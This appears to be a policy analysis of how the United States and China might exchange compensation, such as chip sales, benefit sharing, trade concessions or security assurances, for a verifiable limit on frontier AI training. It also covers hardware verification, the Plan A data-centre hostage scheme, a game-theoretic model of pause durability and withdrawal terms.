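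Chinese companies already rent a lot of computing power abroad. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027. But on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this access, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that accepted rented computing power as compensation would risk similar restrictions throughout the agreement, so it would probably ask to own the chips, much as Iran wanted cash that nobody could freeze again.

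### What American chip sales have bought

The United States has repeatedly changed its rules on which chips China may buy. In April 2025 it halted sales of Nvidia's H20 by requiring licences, and in July it said it would grant them. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's MI308 in China. That December President Trump decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, which does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast as the H20, in return for a 25% share.

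These were trade arrangements, and China promised nothing about its models or data centres in return. The sales therefore can't show whether offering chips would secure a limit on AI, but they do give some evidence of how chips work as something to offer in a deal.

Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips, and reported volumes were still small in July 2026. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders" for the H200, which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own chips. A Chinese company might want H200s while its government worries that they would take customers from Huawei and that Washington could stop the supply again. If so, a licence is worth less to the government, which would sign any agreement, than to the companies that would use the chips.

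The American fee may also have put off some buyers. To keep the same income per chip after paying the government 25%, Nvidia would have to charge a third more, compared with about 18% more under the earlier arrangement. Washington could presumably waive the fee if it wanted to use chips as compensation. Another possible explanation is that Chinese officials were waiting for something better. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that Trump has suggested selling China chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation in two or three years, when they will be several years old.

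China still has some interest in American computing power. Its Commerce Ministry said the November restrictions violated understandings between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures. Days later, it nevertheless extended a pause on its own export controls for gallium and other minerals. American chips already matter in the bargaining over minerals and tariffs, so Washington could not reserve them for an AI agreement.

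Some of the Americans who most want to slow AI down would also object to offering chips as compensation. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, and should keep their lead as large as possible. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that she heard the same argument from several people in Washington, who wanted stricter export controls so that the United States would be able to slow down. When she asked how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks that fear of losing to China keeps changing how large a lead seems sufficient, whatever the measured gap.

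Amodei's argument is strong when the United States slows down alone, because every chip it sells helps a rival that is still racing. It is weaker if both countries agree to stop and can check each other, because the American lead then matters mainly as insurance against a breakout. Even so, chips sold as payment would shorten the time China needs to break out, so the United States would give up some of that insurance.

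### Chips for members, but not the machines that make them

A 2025 draft treaty that would ban the development of superintelligence offers access to AI chips as an incentive to join. Members could buy chips from one another, with sales approved by default, and could make and own chips without other states taking action against them. Chips and chipmaking equipment could not go to countries outside the treaty.

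The presumption of approval does not extend to chip-making equipment. Chips add to a country's computing power for only a few years, but a factory can keep making new ones for much longer. A particular concern was that a country might join, build up its own chip industry with other members' equipment, and then leave. Civilian reactors pose a similar danger under the NPT.

This rule would keep the receiver dependent on later deliveries, which gives it a reason to comply. That dependence might also make the rule hard for China to accept. China has spent years trying to make advanced chips without foreign help, and a supply of finished chips that other governments can stop does not replace a domestic industry. The rule would burden the United States much less, because it already has plenty of chips and its ally Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced ones.

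The drafters accept chip sales because inspectors would monitor how members use their chips. They also considered banning the production of new AI chips, which would be safer if smuggling proved impossible to prevent. Under a ban, however, the world would lose the medical, scientific and commercial benefits those chips could bring, and members would lose one of their main rewards for joining.

### Sharing models and income

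Benefit sharing means giving other states access to AI models, chips or income from AI. Dennis and others (2025), in a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, examine all three forms and several motives for sharing, including economic development, more control over technology for poorer countries, and diplomatic aims.

The idea appeared earlier in Trager and others (2023), who proposed an international body to certify countries whose AI regulation met an agreed standard. Certified countries could refuse to export specialised AI hardware to uncertified countries, or to import goods made there with AI. As with Iran's frozen funds, whether this is a reward or a punishment depends on the starting point.

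Access to a shared AI model is easy to deliver in instalments. The company that runs it keeps the weights on its own computers and lets the other country's hospitals, universities and firms send questions to the model. The company can limit their access from month to month or end it at once. If it hands over the weights instead, the receiver can copy them, and nobody can take them back.

Access to stronger models would still help a state somewhat to build the capability it had agreed to limit. Developers can train a new model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation, which saves them much of the work of developing the abilities themselves. The strongest models can also help researchers build their successors. Chinese experts at a Hong Kong forum in December agreed that the industry was already dealing with this, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders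 Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

The compensating state could reduce these risks by sharing only older models, but China would have little use for them. If its own models are several months behind the best American ones, any model older than that would offer it nothing new. A newer model would be useful to China, but it would also help China more in catching up. Countries without strong models of their own have more to gain, although they can already download many Chinese and American models for free.

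Offering a share of income avoids the danger of handing over capability directly. The payer could send the money every year and stop if it detected cheating. A believable promise to share the proceeds would also reduce the winner's advantage, and in the game-theoretic model a smaller advantage made a pause easier.

The limit would reduce the income being shared, however. Suppose AI companies would have earned 100 a year but earn only 60 under the limit. A country entitled to a tenth gets 6 instead of 10, which gives it a reason to press for looser terms. A fixed yearly sum would not create this incentive.

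A promise to share the income of a future superintelligence is much less reliable than payments that begin now, because the country that controlled such a system might be powerful enough to ignore complaints. This is a commitment problem of the kind Powell describes. Immediate payments would at least give the receiver something before the balance of power changed.

Benefit sharing is probably most useful for the many countries that have no leading AI companies. They would give up little by joining, so a modest standard package might be enough to stop them from hosting data centres for states that wanted to evade the agreement. The United States and China would need separate terms, as Ukraine did.

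### A place in a joint laboratory

Scholefield and colleagues describe several proposals to move the most advanced AI work into an international laboratory. The AI policy researcher Tolga Bilge suggests a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, which alone could train models using more than 10²³ calculations, up to a cap of 2.5 × 10²⁵. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose a Multinational AGI Consortium with a lower limit of 10²⁴. A third group, led by Duncan Cass-Beggs, would set the limit according to risk and let a joint laboratory develop systems too dangerous for separate companies.

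A place in a shared AI laboratory would give each country something close to what it gives up. China and the United States could no longer build the most advanced systems on their own, but Chinese scientists would help build the shared ones. This could ease the fear of being left behind better than money could. The arrangement would appeal much less to the United States if it expected to win a race, because it would be trading its lead for an equal place.

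Members of a joint laboratory could admit a new partner in stages, for example by opening safety research first and work on the strongest models later. They could also expel a partner for cheating, but its scientists would take home what they had learned. Because any country that left would keep this knowledge, the laboratory could make it cheaper for every member to rebuild its own programme.

A narrower body could research only how to keep AI systems under control. Scholefield and colleagues note that Bilge's laboratory would do some of this research alongside its development work. The narrower body would spread less knowledge that could be dangerous, although methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful. It would also offer members less in return for a limit, because they would not share in the most valuable systems.

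American politics currently makes any of these bodies unlikely. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (the Trump administration calls AI "SI", for super intelligence). He has also said he does not want to share the American technological lead with China.

### Tariffs, minerals and aircraft

Trade concessions outside AI barely increase anyone's ability to train models, and China and the United States already exchange them in instalments. In November 2025, China suspended for one year its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. When the year ended, China extended the suspension by only two months, to 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*. Shorter extensions give China more frequent chances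 to withdraw the concession, but American manufacturers can plan little around a supply that may stop in January.

The sums under discussion are small compared with the roughly $82 billion it would cost to idle American AI chips for a year. At their September summit, the two countries agreed on an arrangement for each to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of imports from the other. A cut of ten percentage points would save importers in each country about $3 billion a year.

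China produces nearly all the world's gallium, so a secure supply could be worth far more to the United States than the metal's price. Large purchases can also be part of an offer. In November a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing aircraft, which helped meet a pledge from a summit in May. Such an order can be delivered over several years, and the buyer can threaten to cancel any aircraft not yet delivered.

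But these benefits would go to gallium buyers and Boeing's shareholders, so Washington would still have to find the money if it wanted to compensate the AI companies. Beijing is also already extending its mineral pause to preserve the trade truce, so it would have to offer something more for a limit on AI.

### Promises not to attack

If governments pursue AI largely because they fear what a rival could do with it, offering them gallium or money doesn't address that fear. A country with much better AI might be able to disable its opponent's defences or find its nuclear forces. Security assurances are meant to reduce this fear, and they don't increase anyone's computing power.

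American officials have already given China some general assurances. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said on 1 December 2026 that Washington was seeking neither the "strangulation of China" nor regime change, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). He added that it still insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. Colby was speaking at a public discussion, and a later government could drop these assurances without breaking any agreement.

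Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action by itself. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. It would also be very hard to check, since an outsider cannot tell whether an officer considered an AI's recommendation carefully or approved it without thinking.

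Such promises have the same weakness as Russia's promise to Ukraine. Measures that the other side can observe are more useful. The American and Chinese militaries met twice in November to discuss crisis communications and unsafe encounters between their forces. They could go further, step by step, by giving advance notice of exercises or limiting deployments. These measures would reduce the danger of an accidental war but would not address what a large lead in AI might make possible, so they seem better suited to supplementing other compensation than to replacing it.

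### American and Chinese talks in 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May, the United States and China agreed to begin an official dialogue on AI. The first session took place in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the session. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and that they did not discuss chip export controls.

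Trump and Xi endorsed the idea later that month in Washington. Their governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the next exchange would be "by November 2026" and China said it would be in November, according to the texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

It is unclear whether that exchange took place. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent said, before leaving for Shenzhen, that the two sides would discuss how they test AI systems and would create a direct alert channel. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next session, but no public report seems to confirm that it happened. In December The Free Press Journal, drawing on the South China Morning Post, said that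 the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen.

There is no public sign that the United States or China has offered a concession in return for a limit on AI, and they do not seem to be discussing such a limit. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the talks to produce, at most, a way of reporting incidents. One of them, the former American official Chris McGuire, thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He noted that China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

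Keeping chips out of the talks makes sense for now. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggested in May that separate meetings on chip exports might improve the atmosphere, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. An incident channel requires little of either side and benefits both, so neither needs compensation for it. A limit on training would require a much larger sacrifice, and negotiators who could not discuss chips would be unable to offer one of the few things China might want in return.

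Both governments say they want to keep advancing AI. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. At the Hong Kong forum, Gao Wen, who sits on a Chinese government advisory committee on AI, rejected calls for a slowdown and said that "development is paramount". But he accepted restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals, which leaves some room for a narrow limit.

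Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The main issues left over from Shenzhen are the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce.

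## Ordering and checking an exchange over compute

If the United States and China agreed on compensation for limiting AI, they would still have to decide who moves first and how to check compliance. The published plans follow much the same order. Governments declare their AI chips, gather them in data centres that inspectors can monitor, cap the size of training runs, and keep checking. Each step depends on the one before, because nobody can enforce a cap on training runs without knowing where the chips are.

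### From a declaration to a cap

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full legal draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Some developers already exceed this cap. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. Under the draft, companies could keep running their existing models.

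Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. If each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would need 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the cap. A legal unmonitored cluster is therefore too slow to matter, as long as training methods stay the same.

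Without further restrictions, the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of AI capability is likely to fall. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that it falls to a third each year. After five years at that rate, 16 chips could match today's largest permitted run in about a week. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates of yearly improvement from 3-fold to 60-fold. At 60-fold, the 16 chips would need only a month after a single year. The draft agreement therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers, which is feasible only because few people have the necessary skills, perhaps thousands or tens of thousands.

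To find existing chips, governments would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, intelligence and short-notice inspections. New chips are easier to track because a handful of factories make nearly all of them. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips.

Scher and colleagues would build up to the full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures that governments might accept today. They concede that under the full agreement the United States would give up its lead, industry and financial markets would bear costs, and inspectors might learn secrets. Coe and Vaynman think this last danger makes arms control rare. Scher and colleagues also note that a state that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments had dismantled the chips and the factories, but could break out much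 sooner with the chips still running. Their draft keeps the chips so that people can continue using AI, and relies on inspection and enforcement to make up for the shorter breakout time.

### Chips that report on themselves

A less intrusive method is to build the checking into the hardware. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) treats computing power as one of the most promising places to verify what AI developers do, and discusses "hardware-enabled mechanisms", changes to chip design that let others monitor or control a chip's use. A chip might have to prove its location before it will work, or report whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes, but does not rely on, another version in which the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them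 can stop the others' development by withholding its key.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Under one scheme, technicians would install special-purpose verification devices in each data centre, and the parties would build a separate data centre, checked by both, to analyse sensitive records without revealing them. A rival would then presumably learn whether a training run broke the rules but not how the model worked. This would ease Coe and Vaynman's problem for the data centres, though inspectors would still have to look for hidden chips elsewhere.

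The technology is not ready to replace inspectors. Most chips in use lack such mechanisms, and an owner could refuse to install the software that adds them. Barnett warns that the mechanisms are still prototypes and demonstrations, and would have to withstand attacks by governments. If states do not trust the mechanisms, the last resort is to disconnect the chips and let inspectors confirm that they have no power.

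Better verification would therefore reduce the compensation needed for a limit. If American owners could prove that their chips were only serving customers, they would avoid most of the roughly $82 billion cost of idling the chips for a year.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released its plan, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. The plan describes a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction".

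Under the plan's timetable, as summarised in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. According to *Executive summary*, an outside account of the plan, each country first declares its compute and the whole world temporarily stops training new models. After a long negotiation, training resumes on condition that the leading companies publish their methods. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* adds that the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and move them into data centres that both can audit.

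The table sets out the exchange. The shares of world compute come from *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Gives | Its lead in methods, and a share of world compute that falls from 80% to 35% by 2040 | The chance to overtake in secret |
| Gets | A slower and more open approach to superintelligence | The same, plus American methods and a share of compute that rises from 8% to 20% |
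| Puts at risk | Nearly all its data centres, within China's reach | Nearly all its data centres, within American reach |

The United States would give up relative position more than chips. Forethought estimates that the world's compute will grow roughly 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040, so even a 35% share would give the United States more than 4,000 times the compute it had at the start. China's compute would grow about 25,000-fold. The smaller gap is, in effect, China's compensation. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point, that an enforced tie suits the side that is losing. The United States receives no matching compensation, so it has reason to sign only if it fears the race more than it values its lead.

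### Data centres as hostages

Plan A uses data centres as hostages. Rival rulers once used their children this way, sending them to live at each other's courts. If one ruler broke a treaty, the other could immediately kill the children he held, so the arrangement did not require trust.

In the version Forethought describes, the United States puts almost all its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and its chips stop working unless China keeps sending them encrypted "continue" messages. China puts its own in Canada on the same terms. If one country breaks the deal, the other withholds the messages and destroys the data centres. The plan's term for this is mutually assured compute destruction. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, describes the aim as making progress reversible. If the deal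 collapsed, both countries would lose the compute they had built under it.

An earlier proposal also relied on sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) described a world in which any state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance could expect its rivals to disable its projects. They argued that such projects are relatively easy to sabotage. Under Plan A, each state would deliberately make its own data centres easy for the other to destroy.

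This kind of hostage punishes a cheater and also takes away the means of cheating. Let q be the chance that the rival detects a violation and destroys the data centres in time, L their value, and G the gain from a successful breakout. Cheating does not pay if

qL > (1 − q)G.

Suppose a government values victory at $10 trillion. If q is 80%, data centres worth $2.5 trillion are enough to deter it. That is about 57 gigawatts of capacity at $44 billion per gigawatt. If q is 50%, the data centres have to be worth $10 trillion, or about 227 gigawatts. They therefore work as a hostage only if the rival is likely to respond quickly, and most of the published criticism is about this condition.

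Forethought's main objection is that Plan A holds back software while hardware accumulates. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, with 100 times the original compute, an explosion that would originally have taken a year would take about two weeks. In 2040 it would take less than a day, so inspectors who needed several days to confirm a violation would be too late. The cheater could also copy its new models and methods to another site before losing its data centres.

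The rival also has to be willing to act. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. Under Plan A, the same fear would discourage a government from punishing a cheater, since the cheater could destroy its data centres in return. To prevent rapid rebuilding, each side would also have to destroy chip factories and AI-run industry, which by 2040 could make up most of the physical economy. China would have another reason to hesitate. Each country keeps some older chips in storage, out of its rival's reach, in proportion to what it had before the deal. If both sides destroyed everything else, China's compute would fall from more than half of the United States' to a tenth.

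Barnett makes the best opposing argument, that leaders worried enough to restrain their own countries' AI would probably also be worried enough to enforce the limit. This is plausible for the leaders who sign but less so for their successors, as the American withdrawal from the Iran deal showed. Withholding the "continue" messages may be easier to carry out than bombing, because a government can switch the chips back on if it was wrong. But a cheater would have prepared by disabling the mechanism, so the milder punishment works best against minor violations.

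Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but one false alarm could destroy trillions of dollars of property and perhaps start a war. Forethought also suggests banning new chips and factories while letting software improve slowly. Governments could add hardware later if this went badly, but would find it very hard to destroy hardware they had already built. However, software improvements leak more easily to secret projects and may produce models that are harder to understand. Forethought leans towards starting with software but is unsure which approach is safer.

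### How long a pause can last

Plan A's pause would start in 2035 and last five years. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to study how long two rivals would both be willing to keep such an agreement.

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind the leader. If the leader stops and the follower does not, the follower needs 12 months to catch up rather than six, because about four-fifths of its progress at first comes from copying the leader, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. Gan measures this 12-month response window from the moment the cheating starts.

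During a pause, both countries stop improving their models but keep installing chips. In the example, compute doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later has more chips and catches up faster. After 24 months, the window has shrunk to 5.74 months, although the leader is as far ahead as it was at the start.

Gan then assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other fails to respond in time, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other breaks out. These payoffs assume that survival is worth 1 and full control of the technology is worth another 4, which the two countries expect to split equally in an open race. The chance of catastrophe is assumed to be 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, for example, each receives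 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

A cheater caught within the window falls back to the race, worth 1.0. If p is the chance of being caught, cheating does not pay when

3.2 − 2.2p ≤ 2.5,

which means p must be at least 32%. Inspectors who make m discoveries a month on average will catch a cheater within a window of w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). A shorter window therefore requires a higher m, and each country pays 27m for monitoring. Both would rather race than spend more than 1.5, the difference between restraint and racing.

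| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of the monitoring needed | Value of restraint after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Spending the full 1.5 gives a 32% chance of detection over 6.89 months. The window shrinks to that length in month 18.9, after which monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last until month 31.8. By then, so little of the planned 36-month pause would remain that a breakout could not succeed before development restarted anyway. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never agree, because they would need a window of 13.8 months and have only 12. A two-month delay between detecting a breakout and restarting development would also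 shorten the agreement, moving its end from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

Gan finds that an agreement can last longer if it requires both countries to do the same safety research. This makes cooperation less risky and therefore more valuable, and in the example it extends the agreement to month 25.5. Rivals with similar compute have less time. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could not start at the original monitoring cost.

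The general argument is more reliable than the dates. Gan acknowledges that the values given to survival and control are not based on evidence, and the monitoring cost is also an assumption. The model fixes the leader's own window at 12 months. If that window shrinks too, cooperation may end at month 12.4. The model also assumes that passing the paused leader is decisive in itself. In the example, a follower that did so would still lose the later race to full superhuman capability, so the assumption holds only if a temporary lead is useful, for instance in a war.

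Deterrence is also a weak standard here. With a 32% chance of detection, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it would be willing to pay.

Gan's example does not apply directly to Plan A. It assumes that compute grows fourfold a year, whereas the plan's figures, as quoted by Forethought, show growth slowing to about 1.6-fold a year after 2034. At that slower rate, a rough calculation with Gan's equations suggests that cooperation would end after about four years, still short of the planned five. But Plan A also greatly narrows the gap between China and the United States, which would shorten cooperation. To last five years, cooperation would need much cheaper monitoring or a hostage that raises the penalty for cheating.

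### Where a payment would help

Gan does not consider side payments, so the calculations here extend the model. Suppose the leader pays the follower during the pause and stops paying if it catches the follower cheating.

If both countries gain equally from cooperation, the payment does not help. A payment of 0.1 would end cooperation at about month 18.4 instead of month 18.9, because the leader would have less left to spend on monitoring and a follower that cheats undetected would still collect the money. If the problem is that the window for cooperation is shrinking, the money is better spent on making inspection cheaper.

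A payment does help when one country gains less than the other. Suppose the leader expects to have 60% of the control after an open race. The follower gains only 1.38 from cooperation, while the leader gains 1.62. The follower is more tempted to cheat and less willing to pay for monitoring, so cooperation ends in month 2.9. If the leader pays the follower 0.12, each gains 1.5 and cooperation lasts until about month 8. Paying part of the follower's inspection bill instead would have much the same effect.

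The timing of the payment also matters. If a third party held the money until the pause ended, a follower that broke out would lose it. In the equal case, a payment of 0.1 on these terms would extend cooperation to about month 22. This arrangement works only while the leader's own window stays long, because the leader could also avoid paying by breaking out. And a state that expected a breakout to give it control of the world's most powerful technology might not care about the money.

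### Chips gathered, benefits released

Russia and Ukraine exchanged warheads for fuel in tranches, and the same approach could work for chips. The table shows one possible sequence, using forms of payment that the parties could deliver in instalments.

| Step | What both countries do | What the compensated side receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declare their chips and open a few data centres to inspectors | A small trade concession |
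| 2 | Move the other declared chips into monitored centres, a tenth at a time | More access to AI models or rented compute after each tenth |
| 3 | Search for undeclared chips, for perhaps a year | Money paid into an account held by a third party |
| 4 | Cap training | The money in the account, then yearly payments |

Most of the payment comes late because the early steps involve little loss. Owners can still rent out chips in a monitored data centre, so they mainly pay to move them and give up some privacy. The larger loss comes with the cap, which takes away the prospect of better models. Each country would move the same percentage of its chips at each stage.

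The third step is the weakest. Epoch AI estimates that China has about 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. If the search found 99% of them, the remaining 6,600 could together still reach the draft agreement's cap in less than five days. The Chinese government may not know where all these chips are, so its declaration could be honest but badly wrong. China would have similar doubts about American military sites.

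Scher and colleagues argue that voluntary submission cannot give enough assurance, because some owners will refuse and each government will suspect the other of hiding chips. Payment could still make the search easier. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, buying every smuggled chip would cost about $21 billion, roughly a quarter of the cost of idling American chips for a year. Owners who had bought chips illegally would also need a promise of immunity from prosecution. As with payments for idle data centres, the offer would have to exclude chips bought after its announcement.

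A buyer can pay a state not to train a dangerous model, but cannot reliably pay it to give up one it has already trained, because no known method lets a state prove that it has deleted every copy. Barnett estimates that the weights of the leading freely available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips. Developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a dangerous model, but a few are enough to run it. Once somebody has trained one, inspectors would have to watch even small clusters and check what existing models were doing.

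Barnett uses this to argue that governments may lose the option of restraining AI before they want to use it. Better algorithms and dangerous models are almost impossible to undo, and chips that have spread widely are difficult to find, while a refusal to accept inspections is easier to change. Nobody knows where the points of no return are, so he recommends starting early with steps that cost relatively little, such as tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places and requiring companies to report what their models can do. The first step in the sequence above also costs relatively little, and governments might take it without compensation. Waiting would probably make a later deal more expensive, because inspectors would have more chips to find and companies would have invested more in expectation of further progress.

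### Leaving the agreement

Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. If extraordinary events gave a party reason to leave early, it could do so with four months' notice.

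The case for a fixed period is that nobody yet knows how to define "safe enough". Under a permanent ban, states would give up the benefits of AI even if researchers solved the safety problems, and a condition for ending it written today would probably be wrong. A known end date is also easy to verify. But Finke accepts that companies could use the last months to prepare for rapid development if they did not expect a renewal. A state receiving compensation would have the same incentive to prepare as its last payment approached.

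The four-month notice period is based on how quickly an outsider could catch up. The fastest construction of a leading AI facility so far took about four months. If a country that had not signed obtained enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and began building a data centre for them, a member that gave notice that day would be free to respond by the time the building was ready. If no outsider could develop advanced AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. The recommended notice is short compared with the two years in the Washington Naval Treaty, but START I required only six months and New START three.

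This reasoning protects a member that wants to leave. The remaining members would prefer longer notice, especially if they had paid for the limit. Four months is shorter than the 6.89-month window in Gan's example, but an announced withdrawal is much less dangerous than a secret breakout because the others can prepare from the first day.

Finke's proposal does not deal with compensation, so the parties would have to decide separately what happens to benefits already delivered. The payer can cut off rented compute and model access but cannot recover spent money or shared knowledge. It might recover chips it has sold if the agreement required them to stay in monitored centres until the notice period ends and gave the payer the right to buy them back. That right would be hard to enforce against a state that had decided to leave, unless the chips also needed the payer's regular permission to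 work.

The parties would also have to decide whether payments continue during the notice period. If payments stop as soon as a state gives notice, it has a reason to delay giving notice or to prepare in secret. Continuing them while inspectors still have access would reward the state for giving proper warning. At 6 a year, four months of payments would cost the buyer 2, which may be a reasonable price for the time to respond.

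Under Plan A, leaving would be much harder. A country that wanted to withdraw peacefully would still have nearly all its data centres beside its rival, with chips that needed the rival's permission to run. It would have to negotiate their return or build new ones at home, where the rival would see the construction and might treat it as a breakout.
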